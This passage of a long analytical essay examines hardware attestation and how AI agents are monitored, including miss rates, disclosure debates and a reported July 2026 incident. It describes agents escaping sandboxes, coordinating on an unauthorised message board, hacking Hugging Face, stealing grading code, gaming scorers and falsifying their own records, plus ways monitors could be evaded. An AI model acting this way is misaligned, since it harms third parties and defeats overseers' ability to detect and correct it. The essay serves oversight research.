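That approach has limits too. In September 2026, the same project published another attack, XCA's *Mior* (2026), which redirected memory requests in a different way and again forged reports. The version number is also reliable only if the key that signs it is secure. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the signing keys of an older AMD server chip. Because the chip derives the key for each version from that secret, someone who has it can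 sign a report that lists the latest update.

### When the attacker can open the machine

The three attacks published in 2025 each placed a small hardware device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap became public on 30 September, and TEE.fail followed four weeks later. Battering RAM broke the assumption that each memory address leads to its own place in the memory chips. WireTap and TEE.fail relied on the encryption being deterministic. The same data at the same address always looked the same when encrypted, so an observer could learn something from the encrypted traffic.

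Earlier versions of SGX didn't have this weakness. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that enclaves could use up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Large cloud services need that much memory, but the choice relied on the belief that physical attacks were rare and expensive. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

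They could use the extracted keys to sign false reports that passed as coming from a fully updated Intel machine. They also passed the attestation for Nvidia's protected AI chips while running the work without any protection. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel. Someone who owns the machine can easily do this.

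Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both give this as the reason AMD plans no fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to existing processors couldn't change the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a full repair needs new hardware.

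In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) described a further attack in *DDRop*. They showed that the processor can detect whether its memory is encrypted but not whether it is up to date, so a device built from $159 in parts could make the processor accept old data as new. On Intel TDX, they used this to give a malicious virtual machine the attestation report of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data.

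The manufacturers' position is defensible for a cloud data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that customers trust the cloud company to guard the hardware but not to run the software on it. Customers can reasonably trust the same company with one and not the other, because many threats come from people who can reach the machines only over a network, such as an employee with a stolen password, and who therefore can't attach a device to the memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that insiders, suppliers and governments may get brief physical access, which is enough for an attack.

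The same position is much less helpful to anyone who wants to put a monitor on the monitored party's own machine, because technology that excludes physical attacks offers no guarantee against a man-at-the-end attacker willing to open the case. Some cryptocurrency networks had nevertheless let strangers join with their own computers if the computers could produce a valid report. Chuang and colleagues broke the guarantees of several such systems.

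The main remedy so far is to verify who has the machine as well as what it runs. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine should vouch for it, and Chuang and colleagues say that several networks are moving to such checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of a company that builds on enclaves, finds the large cloud providers only partly ready for them. In Google's cloud, an Intel TDX report proved that the hardware was genuine but not that it was in a Google building. The report in Microsoft's cloud did identify the cloud, but it was hard to verify which Microsoft software ran between the customer and the hardware. The post concludes that customers of all the large providers still have to trust the operator.

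### What attestation could show about an AI monitor

Attestation could let outsiders check promises about AI systems. The best-known working example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it, and Apple publishes the measurements of that software in a public log. Researchers can download the software and look for anything that would store or leak a user's data. If Apple secretly installed a different version, the servers' measurements would not match the log, and phones would refuse to send them requests.

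*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 proposal by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, applies the idea to safety tests. A developer may not want to hand over its model, and an auditor may not want to reveal the test questions. Both can put their material into an enclave, which runs the test and signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test. A user can later check that they are talking to the model that received the score. The researchers built a prototype and ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

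A similar arrangement could cover a monitor. Suppose an AI developer promises a regulator that a certain monitor reviews everything the developer's agents do. An auditor examines the monitor, measures its miss rate at 10%, and publishes its hash. The developer then runs the monitor in an enclave, and the regulator regularly asks for a fresh report. If the developer replaces the monitor with a cheaper one, the hash in the report changes. The regulator doesn't need to see the code, so the design can stay private.

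Attestation reveals only changes to what the hash covers. If the hash includes the alert threshold, the regulator will notice when the developer raises it to reduce false alarms. If the monitor instead reads the threshold from a separate file after starting, the developer can raise the threshold without changing the attestation report, and the monitor will miss far more violations.

The report also can't show that the monitor receives all of the agents' actions. A monitor that receives 90% of them has the same hash as one that receives them all. The developer could build the agents' tools to reject any action the monitor hasn't signed, but the regulator would then need attestation for the tools too. Even if every action goes through the monitor, someone still has to read its alerts and act on them.

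An outsider would also have to trust the chip manufacturers. Census Labs tested attestation on Google cloud machines with Nvidia H100 chips, which many companies use for AI. The basic process worked, but outsiders couldn't independently check some of the firmware it relied on, and the signing process still required much trust in the vendors. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that Intel wrote its TDX firmware in a language that doesn't prevent memory errors, and that one such error could expose the data of protected virtual machines.

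The physical attacks matter more here than in an ordinary cloud, because a developer that attests to its own monitor may also own the building and the servers and control who can enter. A regulator could require the developer to use another company's data centre, or could inspect the hardware and seal it. Either would make tampering harder, but the regulator would be relying on guards and inspectors as well as cryptography.

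### Who controls the machine

Critics have objected to attestation since the first TPMs. Security features normally serve a computer's owner, but attestation lets outsiders demand proof of what software the owner runs and refuse service if they disapprove of it. The owner can't make the chip report something different. A bank, website or film service could use attestation to exclude people who choose unusual software, just as copy protection already excludes some open-source browsers.

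In 2023, Google engineers proposed a way for websites to request attestation of a visitor's browser and device, which they presented as a defence against bots and fraud. Critics feared that websites would use it to shut out new browsers and people who block advertisements, and Google dropped the proposal that November.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggested a compromise in 2003. A computer's owner could tell the chip to attest to whatever software the owner chose, while malware and remote intruders could not. A company could still use attestation to check its own computers, but it would be useless to a game company checking its players' computers, because the players could override the chip.

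The objection that attestation undermines ownership is weaker when the party being checked is more powerful than the party checking it. A phone that checks Apple's servers limits what Apple can do with its own machines, but few people would call that an attack on ownership. A regulator's check on an AI developer would be similar. When a game company checks a player's PC, however, a large company is checking a customer whose only choice is to accept the terms or not play.

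The alternative may be worse, even for players. *TPM-Attest* proposes attestation on Linux in place of anti-cheat software in the kernel. Players would prove which system had started, so no company's driver would need to search the rest of the computer. But the game company would still have to approve the system, and many people choose Linux because they can change any part of it. Someone who compiles their own kernel would produce a hash that isn't on any approved list, even if they have never cheated.

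## What AI agents can reach of their monitors, and what has been measured

Attestation gives a game company some assurance about a computer that belongs to the player. An AI developer rarely needs attestation to check its own agents, because it usually owns or rents the computers they run on. It can pause, copy or replace an agent and read its records. In the language of software protection, the developer is the "man at the end", the party that controls the computer a program runs on.

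That is a far better position than game companies or film studios have ever had, but not every AI deployment offers it. It depends largely on where the model and its monitor run, and on what else the agent can reach from there.

### A hosted agent and a distant monitor

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its accounting software. The agent's model runs in the AI developer's data centre. To open a file or run a command, the agent sends a request to a separate computer, which carries it out and records it. The monitor runs on another machine, reads the record and can block the action.

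The closest precedent is server-side authority in online games, where a player's PC sends only key presses. The agent can likewise affect the monitor only through the actions it submits. It may be able to observe and probe the monitor, but it has no copy to run, and the operator can count its attempts.

A game server can rule out an impossible speed by simple calculation, but a monitor has to judge whether a change to accounting software is harmful or useful. Deleting a thousand records, for example, might be exactly what the company asked for, or a disaster. The monitor's task is therefore closer to that of VACnet, which had to tell aimbots from skilled players.

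The agent's tools weaken the comparison further. A game client sends a few types of message, whereas an agent may write programs, install software and contact other machines. If any of those machines is connected to the monitor's, the agent may have a route to the monitor that the design doesn't show. Game companies also have to keep intruders off their servers, but they don't let players run their own programs inside the data centre.

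But the operator has an advantage that game companies lack, because the monitor can read the chain of thought, the text in which many AI models write out their reasoning as they work. A plan to break a rule may show up there before the agent acts.

### A monitor on the same computer, or with public code

Some agents run on the same machine as their monitor. For example, a programmer might run a coding agent on her laptop, along with a program that checks its commands. That agent might be able to alter the monitor. Other monitors run on remote machines, but their developers have published the code. An agent with that code, enough computing power and any model the monitor needs could run its own copy, though this wouldn't let it alter the official verdict.

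The laptop resembles a player's PC with anti-cheat software on it, except that its owner wants the monitor to work, as she would with antivirus software. She holds the administrator's password, so she can run the agent from an account with fewer rights than the monitor's. Anti-cheat companies sought the same advantage when they moved their software into the kernel. She loses it if she gives the agent full access so that it stops asking for permission.

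Private testing is harder for an agent than for a cheat developer, who can run thousands of trials without anyone noticing. An agent that tried 6,900 cases on its own copy of a monitor would normally leave an entry for each in its command log. The operator can search for these entries, as long as the agent can't edit the log.

### A monitor built from the same model

One advanced AI agent typically monitors another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Sometimes both are the same model with different instructions.

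An agent built from the same model as its monitor might well give the monitor's answer when asked how suspicious an action looks. This puts it close to the position of the codebreaker facing Shannon's one-key cipher, although the agent hasn't stolen anything. The nearest case in copy protection is a pay-television pirate whose cloned card does whatever the genuine card does.

The comparison is inexact, because a cloned card gives exactly the same output as the original, whereas a model's verdict also depends on its instructions, the records it receives and the alert threshold. The agent may lack all of this information. The comparison also leaves out a risk, because smart cards have no learned judgement. If training has led a model to treat certain shortcuts as acceptable, a monitor built from that model may do the same, even without coordination between the two.

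Adding more monitors helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If both come from the same model and miss the same cases, they still miss 10%. An operator can combine models from different developers or generations, but an older model may not understand what a newer one is doing.

### An open-weight model on the user's own machine

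Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without going through a server that could monitor its use. The developer can supply a monitor with the model, but nobody can make the user run it, and the user can delete it. The user, rather than the model, usually has the reason to avoid being monitored.

The developer can't recall the copies, much like a studio whose film is already circulating without encryption. Releasing a safer version doesn't change the old one, just as new AACS keys didn't protect discs that people had already bought.

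Unlike a film, though, a model can act on other people's systems. A bank, mail provider or website can monitor what reaches its own servers, whichever model produced it. Each sees only that traffic, not what someone does with a model elsewhere or offline. Many users also have good reason to keep a monitor running, because an agent's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, harm them first.

### Retraining, penalties and copies

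An AI developer that catches a model misbehaving can try to train the misbehaviour out of the next version. Copy protection and anti-cheat have no comparable remedy. EA, for example, can ban a cheater's account but can't make the person honest.

Retraining can also teach a model to evade the monitor. If a developer rewards the model whenever the monitor doesn't flag it, the model gets far more attempts with feedback than any watermark contest allows. It may learn to follow the rule or only to avoid being flagged, and the monitor's verdicts look the same in both cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade.

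Penalties are a weaker tool against AI agents than against cheaters in online games. A banned player loses a paid account, but it's unclear what an agent loses when its operator ends its run, beyond the chance to finish the task. If the task is impossible anyway, the agent loses nothing, and in the inspection game, such an agent is deterred only if detection is certain.

Failures also spread across copies of a model. The other copies can probably do whatever one copy can, and copies that find a way to communicate can share what they learn, as cheat sellers do on their status pages. If a monitor misses 1% of attempts and 1,200 copies each make one independent attempt, the monitor will almost certainly miss at least one.

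However, about 1,188 of those attempts would raise a flag, and the operator controls all the copies. If the attempts come one after another and the operator halts every copy at the first flag, the chance of any success falls to 1%. This requires the operator to see, understand and act on the flag before the next attempt. A game company can't respond this way, because banning one buyer of a cheat leaves the other buyers playing.

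### The first published figures

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents and sent serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and could read everything an agent saw and did, as well as its chain of thought. Most of the traffic it missed came from custom or local set-ups.

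According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming.

The monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions, and fewer than one in 10,000 produced a moderate alert, so the false-alarm rate at that level was below 0.01% even if every alert was false. Monitors need low rates like this when violations are rare, and a team of reviewers can easily handle a thousand alerts in five months.

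The figures are much less informative about the miss rate. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they hadn't. This result is reassuring, but the test wasn't demanding, since employees are most likely to notice obvious trouble.

High coverage also does not make up for a high miss rate. If a monitor covers 99.9% of traffic and misses 10% of the violations it reviews, about 10.1% of all violations go undetected when violations are spread evenly, nearly all of them in the traffic it covers. The uncovered 0.1%, which would be 20,000 out of 20 million sessions, matters more if violations cluster there.

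Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, test its monitoring. In three weeks, METR found several new weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report (METR, 2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Each agent worked alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. The deployment was hosted, meaning that the models, the test and the monitoring all ran on OpenAI's side.

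The agents escaped anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an examination of the records by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board on an internal service they shared. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

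Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the published description of the test, which indicated that a scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its answer. They spent days looking for a way around this check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

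OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers at the start and received full marks. Their mistake about the scorer protected the test scores for a while, but it also led to a much more serious violation than cheating on a test. In the watermark contests, hiding the design had only slowed people down.

On 19 July, five agents retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's research computers, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). The code was part of a monitor, and the agents had begun with a public description of that monitor.

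Wijk and colleagues' investigation also found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. The penalty of failing a single agent would therefore have done little to deter them.

Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, small parts were false. Even a monitor with sound judgment may reach the wrong verdict if the record it reads has been falsified.

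### Eleven days to an alert

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Engineers rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and the agents had a new board running by 8 July.

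The large-scale attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. On 19 July, eleven days after the board reappeared, unusual activity involving login credentials triggered an alert in OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

Afterwards OpenAI searched the training records with monitors that read the chain of thought, and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the system had become more common as training went on. But OpenAI had improved these monitors using what the investigation had taught it about the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the earlier monitors would have caught it.

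The independent investigation was also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data didn't include all of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark.

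AISI had a smaller incident during its own testing. It had accidentally made a hacking test unsolvable, and the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In both incidents, the model had been given an impossible task before it tried to get at the evaluation, and ordinary security monitoring raised the alarm.

### Wider coverage and faster stops

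The March figures covered coding agents, but the July incident started in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal use of its most advanced models with tools. It describes the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞 summarises that document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The response had changed by 20 September, when an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot, although its environment was supposed to have no such access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

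Detection in 15 minutes is much faster than in eleven days, though one agent breaking one clear rule is easier to spot than a new kind of group behaviour. The human response took much longer than the detection. At ten actions a minute, an agent could take 150 actions in 15 minutes and 1,500 in two and a half hours.

OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a stop through a central system, which halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the order, though people may still need hours to decide whether to give it. The stop takes effect on the servers that produce the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into an experiment. The output also stops if the central system fails.

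The company outlines several layers of monitoring. Simple detectors called probes read the model's internal activity. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation come next, followed by people.

If each layer passes on only what it finds suspicious, the errors combine in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose that four automated layers each pass on 10% of the harmless records and 95% of the real violations that reach them. Only one harmless record in 10,000 gets to a person, which keeps the workload manageable. But only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the violations get there too, even though no single layer misses more than 5%. (OpenAI may let some cases skip layers, which would change the result.)

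*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes several new vulnerabilities found during a three-week check of the monitoring as it stood in July, before OpenAI had finished these changes.

### Testing monitors on invented attacks

Real violations are too rare and too hard to find to make a good test set, so developers measure a monitor's miss rate on synthetic attacks, which are made-up records of an agent doing harm. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published such results.

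Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that a monitor OpenAI formerly used missed from under 1% to 23% of test attacks, depending on how the researchers had prepared the attacks.

At those rates, a monitor would miss fewer than ten of 1,000 violations on the easier test and 230 on the harder one. A developer that ran only the easier test could truthfully report a miss rate below 1% and still have a poor monitor.

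The real miss rate may differ from 23%. It would be lower if deployed agents never produce anything as well hidden as the hardest test cases. Agents may also do something that no tester thought of. And invented records can contain signs of the test, which a monitor may react to and which a real violation wouldn't have. Showing that synthetic attacks represent what happens in deployment is an unsolved problem, according to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026).

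Researchers have also tested whether knowing about a monitor helps a model avoid detection. In one experiment, monitors caught models less often after the models had trained on documents about monitoring. In another, factual knowledge of the monitor alone made little difference. The results suggest that a model can know how a monitor works without being able to use that knowledge, but developers can't learn from such experiments how often an agent would try to use it during ordinary work.

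The number of violations is also unknown. Zero alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent has done anything so serious, or that the monitor has missed it. The lack of alerts is good evidence against frequent and varied violations but poor evidence against a few similar ones. If three such violations had occurred and the monitor had an independent 23% chance of missing each one, it would have missed all three only about 1% of the time. But if all three were of a single kind that the monitor always misses, there would have been no alerts.

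EA has the same difficulty estimating how many cheaters it hasn't caught, but it can draw on reports from players who have met them. An AI agent may do most of its work with nobody else present to report it. AISI has made several revisions to its monitor for cheating in its tests to reduce false alarms, and it checks the monitor against examples that people have found by hand. It still treats the resulting counts as a minimum.

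### How long the current methods may last

A miss rate is also specific to the agent on which it was measured. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. If a new model is less monitorable than the old one, the same monitor will miss more.

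In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a review by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that identifies more than twenty separate ways oversight could get worse. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities, and combined the interviews with published research and their own analysis.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the review, concludes that current methods largely work on current systems but depend on properties that later systems may not share. Today's models mostly reason in readable text and have a limited ability to game tests, and researchers can make some sense of their internal activity.

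Some of the routes are already visible, such as models recognising when someone is testing them. Others depend on design changes. A future system might store its memories as numbers that nobody can read, or keep learning between jobs, so that the model in use is no longer exactly the one the developer tested. Developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

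Lead author Jordan Taylor (2026) called present oversight "Not great, not terrible" in a personal note introducing the review. According to the review, the chain of thought is currently the most informative thing a monitor can read. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight for tasks in which harmful actions plainly look harmful. Methods that examine a model's internal activity are promising but not yet ready to replace monitoring of its chain of thought and actions.

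These are informed judgements, not measurements, and the experts disagreed on several important points, including whether models that reason internally, without writing text, will replace today's models. If they do, monitors will have no chain of thought to read.

Another disagreement was over whether monitoring actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones will be enough. The record in games suggests the answer will vary with the task, since servers stop impossible speeds far more easily than they stop aimbots. Much of an agent's work is more like aiming, because a subtly harmful change to a program can look like a competent one.

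The experts also disagreed about honeypots, which are situations staged before a model's release to give it a chance to misbehave. A model that behaves well in one may be reliable, or it may have recognised the test. Some experts thought that, with enough work, training models to be honest or to make their reasoning clearer could become central to oversight, but it's similarly unclear whether the effects would last outside the training environment.

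After the review, AISI took its own measurements while testing new models before their release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well monitors could follow the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. These reports are more credible because neither company gains from making them.

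Anti-cheat software and copy protection became less effective mostly because people worked to defeat them. An AI monitor can become less effective without any such effort, because its developer has trained a more capable model that needs to write down less of its reasoning. The developer decides when to deploy that model and can first measure how well the monitor works on it.

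## Whether the design of AI monitors should be kept secret

A developer that has measured how well its monitor works must decide how much to publish about the result and the monitor. Outsiders can't judge a safety claim without details. But AI models learn from published text, and many agents can search the web, so whatever a developer publishes may also reach the agents it monitors.

### The case for openness

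Computer security specialists have debated "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, for decades. Hall and colleagues draw lessons for AI from that debate and concede that the idea is "in a technical sense correct".

Critics object to companies relying on secrecy to protect a monitor. Hiding the design keeps friendly experts from finding its flaws without guaranteeing that attackers won't find them. The company may also come to believe that its system is safer than it is. Publishing a flaw pushes the company to repair it and teaches other designers to avoid it.

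The main case study is anonymised data. Organisations used to strip the names from sensitive records, such as census data and Netflix viewing histories, and post the rest online. Some experts doubted that this protected anyone, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers identified people in the published data. Later research produced differential privacy, a mathematical framework for calculating some of these risks.

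Cryptographers invite others to attack their designs. NIST, the US standards agency, chooses new cryptographic methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design. Companies then use the winning methods even in products whose design they otherwise keep secret.

However, Hall and colleagues repeat Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Many specialists study a new cipher, but they might not study one company's internal monitor. Users of a published cipher also still have a secret key, which most monitors lack.

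The evidence from AI monitoring supports outside scrutiny more clearly than it supports publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. The monitoring didn't cover agents outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it missed agents' calls to subordinate agents. METR described another flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaws had persisted out of public view, as Hall and colleagues would expect, but METR found them by working inside the company, and a published description of the monitor might not have exposed them.

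Hall and colleagues also explain how AI differs from other systems that need protection. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so outsiders learn little from the published program alone. It can also be unclear whom to warn about a flaw, since the developer, the owners of the data and the people it describes may all have a stake.

Publishing how a monitor calculates its suspicion score could make the score less useful. The score stands in for harm but does not always match it, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. However, an expert who examines a system without its metrics gets a very incomplete picture of it.

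Hall and colleagues do not resolve this conflict and say they know of no good analogue in security research. Anti-cheat software seems to be one, since game companies keep their detection rules secret for the same reason.

### The case for secrecy

In 2022 a contributor to an online AI safety forum argued that researchers should consider keeping some safety plans off the internet, especially plans for monitoring, whose value may depend mainly on secrecy. The contributor thought that future models could learn the plans from their training data, and that this loss of secrecy might equal or outweigh the benefits of open discussion, which attracts new researchers and produces more plans.

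Secrecy matters only if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and could do serious damage if it knew the monitoring plan but not otherwise. Critics replied that few models would fit this description, because a model clever enough to exploit the plan could probably do similar damage without knowing it. The contributor answered that if AI improved slowly, models might spend a long time in the range of capability where secrecy matters, and that researchers should study the question.

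The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 is some evidence that published material about oversight influences what agents do. But the agents relied on a description that didn't match OpenAI's version of the test, so an accurate account might have done less harm than secrecy or a misleading account.

Under a 2023 proposal, developers would remove alignment research, and perhaps most machine-learning papers, from training data. A model that knew little about its own workings, or about how people test for deception, would be less able to deceive them. According to the proposal, this would reduce general ability only slightly, since the material makes up a tiny part of the training data.

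The most practical objection is that models need this knowledge to help with safety research. It has grown stronger since 2023 because developers now use their most capable models for safety-critical work. The proposal would address this by training a model without the material, checking that it is safe, and only then teaching a specialised copy about alignment. Even that copy would not see the exact procedures developers use to test it.

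Removing material about monitoring from training data would also be incomplete. The 2023 proposal estimates that dropping the main forums and machine-learning papers would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material. If 10,000 documents describe a monitoring method, about 2,000 would remain, and a capable model may need only a few to learn the method. An agent that can search the web may be able to learn it even if none of those documents are in its training data.

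A capable model might also work out that people are watching it even if it never reads about monitoring. Removing texts about monitoring could still hide the details, but experiments so far have given conflicting results on how much knowing them helps a model avoid detection.

Researchers who experimented with the AI-related text in training data said they didn't expect to recommend removing it. They worried that removal would leave models badly informed about AI, and so less useful to safety researchers and to policymakers seeking advice. In their tests, adding positive examples of AI behaviour had worked much better than removing text.

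### Should a developer publish its coverage?

The same disagreement arose in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. One reader worried that publishing the exact share might help a future model avoid the monitor, but acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model would probably assume everything was monitored. An OpenAI employee replied that other companies seemed to be doing worse on monitoring, and that it was more important to make monitoring an industry norm.

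An agent gains very little from knowing only how much traffic is unmonitored. If it knows that the share is 0.1% and breaks a rule at a random moment, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unobserved. If it also knows which systems lack a monitor and can reach one of them, it can break rules there without being observed every time.

Another reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to avoid it. The staff member answered that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that monitors would probably detect the planning because models seemed unable to control their chain of thought. That was a reasonable answer in March. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra's ability to control its chain of thought was "substantially higher" than that of two earlier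 models. A decision to publish based on what current models can't do may look worse a few months later, when other people will already have copied the text.

The 99.9% figure misled people more than it helped agents, because it left out the cybersecurity tests in which the July incident began. OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on those tests, and has said the monitors would probably have caught the activity. A breakdown by type of work might have led outsiders to ask about those tests earlier, but it could also have revealed the gap to an agent.

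### Publishing results but not thresholds

One compromise is to publish how well a monitor performs while withholding its alert thresholds and the prompts, or written instructions, that tell a reviewing model what to look for. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, makes five recommendations of this kind in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. They concern monitoring that reviews an agent's actions after they have happened:

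1. Report the share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble what a real model might do, because the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

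Suppose a company tests its monitor on 1,000 synthetic attacks. The monitor flags 900, later filters pass 700 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 600. If the company publishes only the first result, its miss rate appears to be 10%, although the whole process misses 40%. GovAI's figures would show the 40% miss rate without revealing to an agent which 400 attacks got through.

Current reports leave out much of the information needed to judge how well monitors work. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many violations the new ones miss.

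Davies and Bearman propose related disclosures for monitors that read the chain of thought. Developers would rate how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4, and test whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They would also report how many harmful actions the monitor misses, and how much worse it performs when given only the actions. In one set of METR tests that Charnock and colleagues cite, access to the reasoning raised the average detection rate from 52% to 80%.

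The remaining disclosure is access to the raw reasoning and relevant facts about the model's architecture, which outsiders need to check the other results. Davies and Bearman would give this access only to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, because raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information and competitors could use it to train their own models.

In mid-October 2026, none of the three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reported everything on this list, but together they had covered every item. The main obstacle is therefore probably unwillingness more than technical difficulty. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly because developers could then tune their models to pass them. As a result, outsiders can't easily compare companies that use different tests.

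Detailed results about a monitor can also help an agent evade it. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks overall, but only 2% of attempts to copy data and 40% of harmful changes to code. Outside experts could use that breakdown to see what the developer needs to fix, but an agent could also learn which violation is most likely to succeed. Davies and Bearman ask for some results to be broken down by type of threat, so their proposal carries this risk.

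Security researchers usually handle such information through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. An AI developer could similarly publish the average at once and the breakdown after improving the monitor. This works less well for flaws that nobody knows how to fix. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security for this reason. A monitor's weakness at recognising subtly harmful code, for example, could last through several generations of models.

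Davies and Bearman also hope that publication will give companies a reason to keep their models easy to monitor, since each could see whether its competitors were doing the same. In a discouraging first real test, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite having reported a decline in monitorability, and attracted a good deal of criticism. Davies and Bearman accept that concern for reputation may not be enough.

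### Letting evaluators inside

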